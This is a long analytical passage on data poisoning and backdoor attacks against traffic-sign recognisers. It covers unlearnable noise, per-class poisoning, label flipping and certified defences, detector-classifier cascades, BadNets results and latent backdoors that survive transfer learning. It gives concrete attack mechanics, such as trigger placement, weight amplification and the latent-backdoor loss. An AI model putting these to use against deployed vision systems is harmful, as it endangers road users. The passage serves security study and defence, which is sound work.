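Algebra suggests why the transformation should be nonlinear. If a transformation A is linear, such as a simple change of contrast, then A(x + δ) = A(x) + A(δ). It changes the noise δ in the same way on every image x, so the network can learn the changed noise instead. With a nonlinear transformation such as squaring each pixel value, the noise contributes 2xδ + δ², which depends on the pixel underneath. On a scale from 0 to 1, noise of 0.03 contributes 0.013 at a dark pixel of 0.2 and 0.049 at a bright one of 0.8. The same noise therefore affects each sign differently, which makes it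 less useful as a shortcut to the label.

The paper also reports that its method outperformed adversarial training. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) shows why adversarial training does help against this noise. The training adds its own worst-case noise, which raises the loss again and gives the network something to learn. As the limit on this added noise rose, the training loss on the poisoned data came to match the loss on clean data.

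On CIFAR-10 the ranking was reversed. Huang and colleagues found that four common kinds of augmentation (altered copies of the training images) restored accuracy to 58.5% at best, while adversarial training restored it to about 79%. The two papers used different transformations and images, so neither result gives a general ranking. Still, developers who rely on routine augmentation probably should not expect the 96% that the nonlinear method achieved on signs.

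The 2025 paper also presents a detector that identified poisoned data more than 99% of the time, even though people could not see the noise. That figure is plausible because error-minimising noise is regular enough for a simple network to learn. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* found that even two-layer networks fit it easily.

Both the repair and the detector could do worse against newer noise. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* presents noise designed to survive adversarial training, and *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) describes a line of research on noise that survives augmentation and defensive training. In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025), a network adversarially trained on the altered images reached only 74.5% accuracy, 21.5 points below one trained on the originals. Adversarial training itself may account for part of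 that gap, since it usually lowers accuracy on clean data too.

### Who would deploy the model?

A recogniser that misreads nine signs in ten would fail any test on clean images, so no competent developer would put it in a car. Poisoning that ruins accuracy this badly is therefore much less dangerous on the road than a backdoor, because a backdoored recogniser passes the same test.

The test images have to be clean, however. If a developer downloads a poisoned dataset and sets aside a random fifth of it for validation, those images will contain the noise too, so the network could score very well on them and still fail on the first drive. To see the problem, the developer would need images from another source or a short test with a real camera.

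The damage would then be mostly wasted money and time. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that the victim of an attack on labels may notice the abnormal test errors, but only after spending the computing power, so the attack works as a denial of service.

An attacker might hope to cause a smaller, less obvious loss of accuracy by poisoning only part of the data. Huang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and noise made separately for each image. They also trained the network on the clean part alone.

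| Share of training images altered | Accuracy, trained on altered and clean images | Accuracy, trained on the clean images only |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.95% | 94.95% |
| 20% | 94.38% | 93.75% |
| 40% | 93.10% | 92.56% |
| 60% | 91.90% | 89.77% |
| 80% | 86.85% | 84.30% |
| 100% | 19.93% | No clean images |

The network learns almost nothing from the altered images, but they do not stop it from learning from the clean ones. At every share in the table, training on the mixture gave slightly better results than training on the clean images alone. Poisoning 80% of the data therefore does about as much harm as deleting those images.

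GTSRB would probably be even harder to spoil by poisoning only some of its frames, because they are so repetitive. Reif and colleagues' unpoisoned classifier did well with only two frames of each sign, so an attacker who altered 28 of every 30 frames, or 93% of the set, might leave enough clean frames to train a good recogniser.

Some results suggest that partial poisoning can reduce accuracy more than Huang and colleagues' noise does. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* reports 69.68% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with half the data altered, compared with the roughly 92% that Huang and colleagues' noise would leave.

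The evidence on traffic signs comes from papers that use *particle swarm optimisation*, a search that keeps many candidate solutions and moves them towards the best ones found so far. *Poisoning and Evasion Attacks Against Deep Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) used it to craft images that lowered a sign recogniser's accuracy when added to the training set. *Data Poisoning Attack Using Hybrid Particle Swarm Optimization* (2022) also required the poisoned images to have correct labels and gave the attacker no access to the inside of the target network. It reports a clear loss of accuracy with "a small portion" of GTSRB poisoned. *Data Poisoning Attacks with Hybrid Particle Swarm Optimization Algorithms Against Federated Learning* reports the same for a model that several vehicles train together. These results are evidence that the attacker doesn't need to control everything.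 However, the loss could be clear but still small, and a recogniser that lost five percentage points of accuracy would still read most signs.

### One class at a time

An attacker can also add the noise to only one class, which is more worrying. Huang and colleagues altered every training image of a bird in CIFAR-10 and left the other nine classes clean. When the bird images all shared one noise pattern, the network misclassified almost all the birds in the test set, but its accuracy on the other classes hardly fell. In a test on faces, they altered the photographs of 50 of the 10,575 people. The network recognised clean photographs of those 50 people 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else.

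Applied to stop signs, the same method could give a recogniser that reads everything except stop signs. Overall accuracy would barely show it. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a study of vehicle sounds, states the limit as

ΔAcc_max ≤ β

where β is the share of the data that belongs to the attacked class. Trucks made up about 3% of the training examples in that study, so a model could misclassify every truck and lose at most about 3 percentage points of overall accuracy.

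A developer can find such a failure without a special detector by checking the model's accuracy for each class on clean images. The attacker also needs to alter nearly every image of the class, which is hard when the developer combines images from several sources. Even then, the attacker cannot choose when the model fails or what it reports instead.

Class size matters for signs too. Reif and colleagues' attack, which swapped priority-road and give-way signs, lowered overall accuracy by about 12 points because both classes are large. Swapping rarer signs would have caused a smaller and less noticeable drop.

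### Label flipping

*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) defines *label flipping* as an attack that changes labels but leaves the images alone. The images look normal, but anyone who compares a flipped label with its image can see the mistake.

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, provide a figure for GTSRB, although they measured how much flipping a defence can provably withstand and not how much damage an attack does. Their method splits the labels into k separate groups and trains one small classifier on each. All the classifiers then vote on a test image. A flipped label lies in only one group, so it can change only one vote. If n₁ classifiers vote for the winning class and n₂ for the runner-up, the number of flips that cannot change the result is about

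(n₁ − n₂) / 2

rounded down. The division by two is there because a vote that moves from the winner to the runner-up narrows the gap by two. If 376 of 400 classifiers vote "stop" and 23 vote "give way", no set of 176 flipped labels can change the answer.

With 400 classifiers, at least half of the GTSRB test images were classified correctly and guaranteed to stay so after up to 176 label flips, or 0.45% of the training labels. Using 50 classifiers instead raised clean accuracy from 95.80% to 97.09%, but the guarantee covered only 25 flips. The method assumes that the attacker has not tampered with the images, because every classifier uses features learned from the whole unlabelled set.

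The guarantee is much weaker against an attacker who can change images too. Half of the test images were safe against 20 insertions or deletions, with a clean accuracy of 89.20%. Altering an image counts as one deletion and one insertion, so the guarantee covers only ten altered training images. A backdoor attacker who poisons 1% of GTSRB alters 392. *Run-Off Election* (2023) raised the share of GTSRB images with a guarantee by up to 3.4 percentage points by changing how the classifiers vote.

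These guarantees also cover another triggerless attack, described in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), in which the attacker tries to make the model misclassify one particular test image. Each guarantee applies to a single test image and holds even if the attacker uses the whole budget to target it.

The true tolerance may be higher than 176 flips, since the calculation assumes that a single flipped label is always enough to change a classifier's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many flips each classifier can withstand. On CIFAR-10, this method guaranteed tolerance of up to 26.5% more flips for the median test image, using ten classifiers instead of 1,000. The paper's main results are for idealised networks of infinite width, so a similar gain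 on a practical sign recogniser is possible but unproven.

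## What changes when a system first finds the sign and then classifies it?

Nearly all the attacks described so far target a classifier that receives an already cropped sign. In a car, the system has to find the sign first. Having two stages gives the attacker more places to interfere, but it also creates more points where the trigger can be lost before it reaches the component that would respond to it.

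### One frame through Faster R-CNN

Gu and colleagues list the layers of the Faster R-CNN network they attacked, so we can follow a frame through it. Suppose the camera delivers a 1,280×800-pixel frame containing a stop sign 64 pixels wide with a sticker on it.

Five convolutional layers first turn the frame into a coarse grid of features that the rest of the network shares. The layer settings imply one grid position for every 16 pixels in each direction, so this frame gives about 80×50 positions, with 256 numbers at each. The numbers at each position depend on a square of the frame about 139 pixels wide. An attacker who pastes stickers into training frames changes which features these layers learn to detect. In one backdoored network, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last shared layer that were active only when the sticker was present.

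The region proposal network then evaluates nine candidate boxes at each position, or about 36,000 in this frame. For each box it outputs two scores, for "object" and "background", and four numbers that adjust the box's position and size. It passes only the boxes with the highest "object" scores to the next stage.

Pooling converts the features inside each remaining box to a 6×6 grid, whatever the size of the box. This step has no weights, so poisoning cannot change it, but it passes on any error in the box. The last part of the network assigns each region a class, which can be "not a sign", and adjusts the box again. It has a separate set of four box outputs for every class.

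Training adds up the losses of these four outputs (leaving out their weights):

L = L_object + L_proposal box + L_class + L_final box

The two box losses apply only to regions that match a labelled sign, since background has no correct box. The effect of a poisoned frame on what the network learns therefore depends on which part of the annotation the attacker changed.

| Change to the annotation | Object or background | Proposal box | Class | Final box |
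|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong class, same box | Correct | Correct | Wrong sign | Correct, but learned under the wrong class |
| Box deleted | "Background" | Nothing to learn | "Not a sign" | Nothing to learn |
| Box added where there is no sign | "Object" | False box | False sign | False box |
| Box moved or resized | Wrong for some candidates | Wrong | Wrong for some regions | Wrong |

An attacker who changes only a sign's class label corrupts one of the four losses, while the other three still train the network to find the sign correctly. But in end-to-end training, all four losses adjust the shared layers, so a false class label can also affect how well the network finds signs.

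### The same frame through a cascade

*A Two-stage Learning Approach for Traffic Sign Detection and Recognition* (Chiu, Lin and Tai, 2021) describes a cascade that uses Faster R-CNN only to find signs. The cascade crops each detection and resizes it to 40×40 or 224×224 pixels, depending on the classifier. A separately trained classifier then assigns the crop to one of 22 sign types or a "non-sign" class.

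The attacker could corrupt the frames and boxes that train the detector, or the crops and labels that train the classifier. Each stage's losses adjust only that stage's weights, so a false label in the crop dataset can't change where the detector places its boxes.

Cropping and resizing involve no learning, but they determine what the classifier receives. The image-scaling attack, which hides a trigger in the few pixels that remain after shrinking, works on stored training images because the attacker knows their size. On the road, a sign's size in the frame changes as the car moves, so the attacker can't predict which pixels will remain, a problem that a physical sticker avoids.

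The two training sets are not always separate. Chiu and colleagues took 711 of their 10,474 classifier training images from the detector's own false detections, to teach the classifier what to reject. In the system built by Li and colleagues, a crop gets its sign label only if the detector's box has an IoU above 0.5 with the annotated box, and otherwise counts as background. If an attacker moved the annotated boxes of stop signs far enough, correct detections of those signs would enter the classifier's training set as background, without any change to the class labels. Neither paper tested such an attack.

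### Which stage has to fail

The attacker's goal determines which stage has to go wrong.

| Goal | Finding the sign | Naming the sign | What to poison in a cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | Has to work | Has to fail | The classifier |
| Disappearance | Can fail | Can fail instead, by rejecting the crop | Either model, but the classifier only if it can reject crops |
| Phantom sign | Has to report a region with no sign | Has to accept the region as a sign | The detector, the classifier or both, depending on what the unpoisoned model does |

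Of these goals, only misclassification requires the first stage to detect the sign. If the sticker makes a clean detector miss the stop sign, the car may still fail to stop, but not because of the backdoor.

An attacker who wants a sign to disappear from the system's output can poison either the detector or the classifier. But if the classifier has no "non-sign" class and no minimum confidence, it assigns a sign class to every crop, so the attacker has to poison the detector.

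A phantom sign has to get past both the detector and the classifier, though the attacker doesn't always have to poison both. Chiu and colleagues tuned their detector to miss as few signs as possible. On urban video it missed 17 of 1,257 signs but produced 1,985 false detections, many of them signboards and circular shapes. An attacker could put a trigger on such an object and poison only the classifier, because the unpoisoned detector might well pass the object on to the classifier.

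The opposite attack poisons the detector and relies on a clean classifier to accept the false region. A "non-sign" class makes this harder, to varying degrees. On video, one of Chiu and colleagues' classifiers for mandatory signs scored 93% on non-sign crops. The same type of network scored only 53% for danger signs, where triangular shapes often caused false detections. Those crops were ordinary detector errors, and a phantom designed to resemble a real sign would probably get through more often.

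### One poisoned model or one poisoned network

Poisoning a jointly trained detector can help the attacker at both stages. If the attacker adds stickers to stop signs in the training frames, changes their class labels and leaves their bounding boxes in place, the poisoned frames train the first stage to find stop signs with stickers and the second stage to misclassify them.

In a cascade with a poisoned classifier, the detector gets no such training, and its training data may not include any signs with a yellow square on them. The sticker therefore has to be conspicuous enough to trigger the classifier's backdoor without preventing the detector from finding the sign.

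An attacker who poisons the classifier in a cascade needs only crops and class labels, not bounding boxes. The detector isn't poisoned, so its mAP on clean frames doesn't change, and replacing it leaves the backdoor in place. Replacing the classifier removes the backdoor, provided the new one is trained on clean data. A jointly trained network has no part that can be replaced as cleanly to remove a backdoor.

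The two designs also differ in where a trigger can work. A cascade's classifier receives only the crop, so a trigger on the pole below the sign has no effect on it unless the crop includes the trigger. In the Faster R-CNN network that Gu and colleagues used, the features inside a sign's box depend on pixels well outside it, so the network could in principle learn to respond to an object beside the sign.

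### Multiplying the chances

For a misclassification backdoor in a cascade's classifier, the chance of success in one frame is

P(success) = P(sign found) × P(trigger inside the crop and legible after resizing) × P(classifier responds)

Suppose the detector finds 90% of signs with stickers, the trigger survives cropping and resizing in 80% of those cases, and the classifier responds to 95% of the triggers that reach it intact. The attack then succeeds in 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 ≈ 68% of frames. An experiment on well-made crops would measure only the last factor, giving an attack success rate of 95%.

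The middle factor has no counterpart in those experiments. A detector's box can count as correct and still cut off the sticker. If the box covers only the upper 60% of a sign, its IoU with the true box is 0.6, which passes the usual threshold of 0.5. But a sticker near the bottom edge lies outside the crop.

Distance is the other problem, because a classifier may classify a sign correctly from too far away to detect the trigger on it. Chiu and colleagues ignore signs smaller than 25×25 pixels, which corresponds to about 50 to 60 metres from their camera. At that size, a sticker one-fifth as wide as the sign is five pixels across, and at half the distance it is about ten. Li and colleagues resize every crop to 64×64 pixels, which makes such a sticker about 13 pixels wide in the classifier's input at any distance, but enlarging a distant sticker adds no detail to the original five pixels. Zimmer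 and colleagues found that their classifier could still recognize signs of 18×18 pixels, on which the same sticker would be less than four pixels wide.

A paper can mention a two-stage architecture and still report success rates for the classifier alone. Zimmer and colleagues tested their infrared evasion attack digitally on what they call two-stage architectures, but these tests used classifiers on cropped signs from GTSRB and LISA. The success rates therefore measure only the classification step, with the sign already found.

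### When the factors depend on each other

Multiplying three separately measured averages gives the right answer only if the factors are independent. They usually aren't, because distance, blur and darkness make the sign harder to find and the trigger harder to recognise in the same frames.

Suppose half the frames show the sign from nearby and half from far away, with these illustrative probabilities:

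| Frames | Sign found | Trigger legible | Classifier responds | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 88% |
| Far | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 6% |
| Product of the column averages | 0.74 | 0.575 | 0.775 | 33% |

The actual success rate over all frames is the average of 88% and 6%, or 47%. Multiplying the column averages gives 33%, which is too low because the good conditions tend to occur together. The formula is exact if each later factor is measured only on the cases that passed the earlier steps, so that legibility is measured on the signs the detector found and response on the triggers that arrived intact.

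A larger trigger sticker is easier for the classifier to recognise, but it covers more of the sign and may stop the detector from finding it. An attacker who tests stickers only on cropped images of signs might therefore choose one that is too large to work on the full system.

A car also sees the same sign in many frames, so an attack that succeeds in one frame may still fail on the road. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), a study of evasion attacks on commercial systems, evaluates speed-limit attacks by whether the system displays the correct sign as the car passes it, and stop-sign attacks by whether the system displays the sign before the car reaches it. By that standard, a backdoor that works only at close range could activate too late if the system has already recognised the stop sign from further away and kept it on the display.

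### When one stage checks the other

In many cascades, the broad family that the detector assigns can block a backdoor by accident. Chiu and colleagues tested a cascade with three families (mandatory, danger and prohibitory) and a separate classifier for each. If an uncompromised detector puts a sign in the danger family, the classifier for that family can't label it a speed limit, whatever trigger it carries, because its only possible outputs are danger signs. A system could instead use one classifier for all signs and compare its output with the family the detector assigned. A mismatch would expose the attack, though ordinary errors can also cause mismatches.

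The family label doesn't protect against a change from 30 to 80 km/h, because both signs belong to the same family. Changes within a family are also the easiest to make, as Barni and colleagues found with their wave. Zimmer and colleagues saw a similar pattern with their evasion attack. In dim light, they turned GTSRB speed limits into the lowest limit in 96% of cases and into the highest in nearly 100%, but turned stop signs into speed limits in only 76%.

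A family label also gives the attacker another target, because a clean classifier can't correct the family if a poisoned detector gets it wrong. But the attacker has less control over the result, since the clean classifier still determines the exact sign. In Chiu and colleagues' system, the danger family contains only one type of sign, so the classifier labels anything sent there as either that sign or "non-sign".

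Removing the three families increased the detector's false detections on the urban videos from 1,436 to 1,985. The detector also missed more signs, although the paper's figures for this are inconsistent. It lists 50 missed signs out of 1,257, which is 4%, but gives a miss rate of 2.2%.

Li and colleagues' system, which instead combines the two models' scores for the exact sign, worked best on ordinary images with these weights:

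combined score = 0.4 × detector score + 0.6 × classifier score

Suppose a poisoned classifier gives a stop sign 0.95 for "speed limit" and 0.03 for "stop", while a clean detector gives 0.05 and 0.90. The combined scores are 0.59 for "speed limit" and 0.38 for "stop", so the system mislabels the sign. If the detector is poisoned instead and the scores are swapped, "stop" scores higher, by 0.55 to 0.41. With these weights, a confident clean model can outweigh a poisoned one on the name of a sign only if the clean model is the classifier.

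### The BadNets detection experiment

Gu and colleagues ran the best-known backdoor test on a two-stage sign detector. They trained Faster R-CNN on the 8,612 US images mentioned earlier, sorted into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. Their three triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed near the bottom of the sign.

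They made the poisoned images by using the annotated boxes to locate each sign and scaling the trigger to match its size. They could not adjust the trigger to the sign's angle because the annotations didn't record it. They gave no poisoning rate for this experiment, so the results can't show how few poisoned images an outsider would need.

In the first version of the attack, the network had to read stop signs with the trigger as speed limits.

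| Network | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | Not reported |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues describe the average clean accuracy as comparable to that of the honest network, and for the yellow square and the flower it is within a point. But accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs, the target class, fell by between 3.6 and 12 points. This may be because the poisoned stop signs made "speed limit" a less coherent class, although results also vary between training runs. A customer who checked each class separately would have had reason to question at least the bomb network.

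The second version of the attack used the yellow square to make the network give any wrong label, chosen at random during training. The backdoored network correctly classified 86.4% of clean signs but only 1.3% of signs with the square. Gu and colleagues interpret this to mean that the network assigned more than 98% of signs with the square to one of the other two classes.

For this version, Gu and colleagues ran a control that many backdoor experiments lack. They tested the network without the backdoor on the stickered signs, and its accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0%, so the sticker causes some errors by itself. Accuracy fell most on speed-limit signs, from 88.3% to 72.6%, perhaps because the sticker covered part of the number, which is in the lower half of a US speed-limit sign.

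The control also helps with the first version. The honest network still correctly classified 81.3% of stop signs with the yellow square, so it could have read at most 18.7% of them as speed limits. The backdoored network did so in 90.3% of cases. At least 70 points of that figure must come from the backdoor. (The two sets of results give slightly different clean accuracies for the honest network on stop signs, 89.7% and 87.8%, which is too small a difference to matter here.)

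*Fine-Pruning* (2018) repeated the random-label attack on Faster R-CNN with 6,889 training and 1,724 test images. It reports a clean accuracy of 85% and a success rate of 99.2%, which it defines as

1 − (accuracy with the trigger / clean accuracy)

Gu and colleagues' backdoored network scores 98.5% on this measure, while the sticker alone produces a score of 8.9% on their clean network. The close agreement suggests that the original result was not a fluke of one training run.

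Gu and colleagues also put a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence. That figure is the network's score for one image, not the attack's success rate. One success in one attempt is statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as about 5%.

Neither the original paper nor the 2019 journal version scored localisation separately. Both report accuracy by class, with no mAP, IoU or count of missed signs, and neither explains how a missed sign affects accuracy. If a miss counted as a failed attack, the 90.3% would already include the chance of finding the sign, which is the first factor in the success formula, and each factor would have to be at least 90.3%. If the figure covers only signs that the network found, it leaves out the first factor. In the random-label attack, missed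 signs could also account for some of the low accuracy, which would make it partly a disappearance attack.

*FIGhost* (2025), which uses fluorescent ink as a physical trigger, reports success rates of at least 94.23% on detectors including Faster R-CNN.

### Experiments on full pipelines

A limited literature search found no experiment that poisons one model in a traffic-sign detector-and-classifier cascade and then measures the whole system. In the closest match, *SoK: On the Survivability of Backdoor Attacks on Unconstrained Face Recognition Systems*, Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) poisoned one model at a time in 20 versions of a face-recognition pipeline.

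This pipeline runs three networks in sequence. A detector finds the face and landmarks on it, such as the eyes. Software uses these landmarks to crop and straighten the face. An antispoofer then rejects photographs and video replays, and an extractor turns the face into a list of numbers that the system compares with those of enrolled people. In the attack, an insider enrols while wearing the trigger. Anyone else who later wears it should match the insider.

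Le Roux and colleagues call their measure the *survival rate*:

survival rate = detector's average precision × antispoofer's acceptance rate × extractor's false-match rate

The acceptance rate is measured only on faces the detector found, and the false-match rate only on pairs of faces that passed both earlier steps. This is the conditional version of the success formula for signs, but it is not strictly a probability, because average precision depends on how the detector ranks its detections as well as on how many faces it finds.

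The results below come from one of the 20 pipelines. The patch is a small square, and the wave is a sinusoidal pattern like the one Barni and colleagues used, laid over the whole face. The two attacks on the detector make it misplace the facial landmarks, so the software straightens the face incorrectly.

| Poisoned model | Trigger | Detector | Antispoofer | Extractor | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
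| Detector | Wave | 97.4% | 97.6% | 98.3% | 93.4% |
| Detector | Patch | 99.5% | 35.5% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Antispoofer | Wave | 94.2% | 97.7% | 89.6% | 82.5% |
| Antispoofer | Patch | 99.3% | 43.3% | 2.9% | 1.2% |
| Extractor | Wave | 94.2% | 79.4% | 95.3% | 71.3% |
| Extractor | Patch | 99.0% | 20.5% | 97.8% | 19.8% |

The last row shows that testing one stage alone can greatly overstate an attack's success. The poisoned extractor produced a false match for 97.8% of the pairs that reached it, but the whole attack succeeded only 19.8% of the time because the antispoofer had already rejected most of the faces.

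Cropping and alignment can make a trigger less effective. The poisoned antispoofer accepted 99.9% of fake faces with the patch when tested alone, but only 43.3% in the pipeline. With a trigger the attackers had optimised pixel by pixel, its acceptance rate fell from 100% to 7.0%. Le Roux and colleagues think the alignment step probably damaged the pattern. A sign cascade also crops and resizes its images, so a finely tuned pattern could be damaged in the same way.

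The most successful attack in the table poisons the first model. Le Roux and colleagues suggest that the later networks fail, even though they weren't poisoned, because badly aligned faces are unlike anything in their training data. A sign detector trained to draw misplaced boxes might similarly cause errors in an unpoisoned classifier. However, the attacker would have trouble choosing the resulting label. The face attack only needs two distorted faces to match each other, while changing "stop" to "speed limit" requires the classifier to output a specific wrong label.

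Some of the success may have little to do with backdoors. When only the antispoofer was poisoned, the clean extractor still matched 89.6% of the pairs with the wave, compared with 2.9% of those with the patch. The wave evidently makes different faces look alike to a clean network. Multiplying the three clean models' rates for the wave (94.2%, 79.4% and 89.6%) gives about 67%, close to the 71.3% with a poisoned extractor. This estimate is rough because the rates come from different sets of faces, but it suggests that most of the wave's success against this pipeline might need no poisoning. The patch gives much clearer evidence of a backdoor, since poisoning the extractor raised the patch's false-match rate from about 3% to 98%.

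The antispoofer, which had no backdoor, also worked badly. In the untouched pipeline it rejected 96.0% of genuine, unaltered faces, although its error rate was below 3% when tested alone. The 19.8% survival rate therefore partly reflects this high rejection rate. If the antispoofer had accepted 90% of the faces with the patch, and the other rates had stayed the same, the attack would have succeeded 87% of the time. An end-to-end test of a sign cascade would need to report the system's performance on clean frames, so that readers can tell a robust system from a broken one.

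Le Roux and colleagues also tried a physical trigger, a beige sticky note held in front of the camera. The poisoned extractor responded to it every time in digital tests. In the full pipeline with ten real people, the survival rate was about 70% for pictures taken on the same day and about 20% for pictures taken on different days, probably because the lighting had changed. Comparing pictures across days is demanding because both have to trigger the backdoor in the same way. A sign classifier has to respond to only one image at a time, but it also has to cope with changes in light, distance and motion.

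## Does the backdoor survive when the buyer retrains the model?

A customer who uses a network exactly as delivered gets the whole backdoor. Developers who download a pre-trained model usually retrain it first, because their signs or classes differ from the publisher's. This retraining, called transfer learning, overwrites some of the weights that may hold the backdoor. How much of the backdoor survives depends largely on which weights the developer changes.

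### Which layers the buyer keeps

The convolutional layers of a network detect edges, colours and shapes, which are useful for reading signs in any country. The fully connected layers at the end turn those features into a class. A developer with few images therefore often copies the convolutional layers from a downloaded network, *freezes* them so that training can't change them, and trains only the later layers. Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) call the downloaded network the *teacher* and the retrained one the *student* in *Regula Sub-rosa*. They note that tutorials from Google and Facebook recommended retraining only the last layer.

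Frozen layers compute the same thing in the student as in the teacher. If the attacker's training made some neurons in those layers respond to a yellow square, they will still respond to it in the student. The buyer's clean images contain no yellow squares, so training on them doesn't correct this.

However, the new layers also don't learn what the signal is supposed to mean. Training changes the weight between neuron i and neuron j in the next layer in proportion to

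∂L/∂w_ij = a_i × δ_j

where a_i is the output of neuron i and δ_j measures how the loss depends on the input to neuron j. A neuron that responds only to the trigger has an output of zero on every clean image, so the gradient is zero too. If the buyer trains the new layers from scratch, the weight stays near its random starting value, or shrinks towards zero if the training software penalises large weights. A trigger on the road should therefore disturb the classifier without pushing it towards any particular label.

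### From US signs to Swedish signs

Gu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives retraining, using a Faster R-CNN network that they had backdoored on US signs. In their scenario, a developer downloads the network to build a recogniser for Swedish signs. The developer expands the output from three classes to five, keeps the convolutional layers and retrains all three fully connected layers from scratch on clean Swedish images. The developer presumably also keeps the region proposal network, since it is convolutional, although the paper doesn't mention it separately. As a control, Gu and colleagues retrained a US network without the backdoor in the same way.

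| Swedish signs | Honest network: clean accuracy | Honest network: change with trigger, in points | Backdoored network: clean accuracy | Backdoored network: change with trigger, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 68.1% | −17.3 | 63.5% | −22.6 |
| Mandatory | 55.3% | −4.8 | 69.0% | −22.3 |
| Other | 59.3% | −2.4 | 61.4% | −17.2 |
| Information | 69.5% | +2.4 | 74.0% | −11.6 |
| Prohibitory | 89.7% | −4.3 | 85.8% | −8.3 |
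| Average | 72.7% | −2.5 | 74.9% | −13.3 |

The backdoored network was slightly more accurate than the backdoor-free network on clean signs, so its accuracy would give the buyer no reason to reject it. The trigger lowered the backdoored network's accuracy by 13.3 points, to 61.6%, and the backdoor-free network's by 2.5 points, to 70.2%, which suggests that the backdoor itself accounts for about 10.8 points of the larger drop. On warning signs, the trigger lowered the backdoored network's accuracy by 22.6 points, but it also lowered the backdoor-free network's by 17.3, probably because it hid part of the sign. These estimates are rough because they come from one pair of networks, whose accuracies on clean mandatory signs differ by 13.7 points.

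Gu and colleagues also found that the neurons that responded only to the trigger in the US network did the same in the Swedish one. Retraining therefore preserved the trigger detector but removed most of the attack's effect. The US network was apparently the random-label version, whose accuracy the trigger had cut from 86.4% to 1.3%. After retraining, the network read most triggered signs correctly.

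### Strengthening the signal

An attacker can amplify the backdoor signal before publishing the model. Gu and colleagues multiplied the input weights of the trigger neurons by a factor k, then retrained each strengthened network on Swedish signs. For a neuron with output max(0, w·x + b), a larger w strengthens the response to the trigger.

| k | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with trigger | Gap in points |
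|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9% | 61.6% | 13.3 |
| 10 | 71.3% | 49.7% | 21.6 |
| 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% | 23.2 |
| 30 | 65.3% | 40.5% | 24.8 |
| 50 | 62.4% | 34.3% | 28.1 |
| 70 | 60.8% | 32.8% | 28.0 |
| 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% | 28.6 |

According to the paper's text, setting k = 20 lowers accuracy by 3% on clean images and 25% on triggered images. The table's figures are less favourable to the attacker, since raising k from 1 to 20 lowers clean accuracy by 6.6 points and triggered accuracy by 16.5 points. The 25% figure matches the drop from the honest network's accuracy on triggered signs (70.2 − 45.1 = 25.1), but clean accuracy is 4.4 points below that network's, not 3.

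A factor of k = 10 looks like a better choice for the attacker. Raising k from 1 to 10 lowers accuracy on triggered signs by 3.3 points for every point lost on clean signs, while raising it from 10 to 20 lowers it by only 1.5. At k = 10, accuracy on clean signs is 1.4 points below that of a network without the backdoor. Above k = 50, the gap between clean and triggered accuracy hardly grows.

Clean accuracy falls steadily as k rises, so the neurons must respond to some ordinary signs as well as to the trigger, at least once the larger weights outweigh the bias b. The strengthened models might therefore do worse on clean US signs too, which a careful downloader could test before retraining. Gu and colleagues give no US results for these models.

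### A backdoor that the buyer completes

Yao and colleagues designed a *latent backdoor* to make the student output one chosen wrong label, even though the teacher lacks that label. In their traffic-sign test, the teacher classifies German signs into the 43 classes of GTSRB, and the student classifies US signs into 17 classes from LISA. Both models have eight layers. The student's developer freezes the six convolutional layers and retrains the last two.

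The attack links the trigger to the features of the target class instead of to its label. Suppose the target is the US stop sign. The attacker temporarily adds that class to the German teacher, using a few photographs of US stop signs. The next step is to compute a trigger pattern that makes other signs produce similar outputs to stop signs at the sixth layer. The attacker then adjusts the teacher's weights to minimise

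J = ℓ(f(x), y) + λ × D(F₆(T(x)), φ)

Here ℓ is the ordinary loss, F₆ is the output of the sixth layer, T(x) is an image with the trigger, and φ is the typical sixth-layer output for a US stop sign. D measures the difference between two outputs, and λ sets the weight of that difference. The first term keeps the teacher accurate on ordinary signs. The second makes the sixth-layer output for a triggered sign resemble the output for a US stop sign. Finally, the attacker restores the original output layer, which removes the US stop sign from the list of classes.

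The backdoor in the published teacher is incomplete because the trigger produces the features of a US stop sign, but the teacher has no class for that sign. The buyer completes it by training the student on clean US signs, which teaches the new layers to label those features "stop". If a triggered speed-limit sign and a real stop sign produce similar enough outputs at the sixth layer, the later layers can't distinguish them, however the buyer trains those layers. The buyer can't find the backdoor by inspecting the training images, which are clean, or by testing the teacher's labels, which don't include the US stop sign.

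| Images of the target class used by the attacker | ASR in the student | Student's clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 images from LISA | 100% | 85.6% |
| One image from LISA | 70.1% | 83.6% |
| The attacker's own street photographs of stop signs | 100% | 88.8% |
| One of the attacker's own photographs | 67.1% | 87.4% |

A student trained from a clean teacher reached 84.7% accuracy on LISA, so the attack reduced accuracy little or not at all. The single-image results are averages over repeated runs. The paper gives the number of street photographs as 10 in one place and 16 in another. For the LISA rows, ASR is the share of 340 triggered German sign images that the student assigned to the target class. Yao and colleagues report that triggered US images gave matching results.

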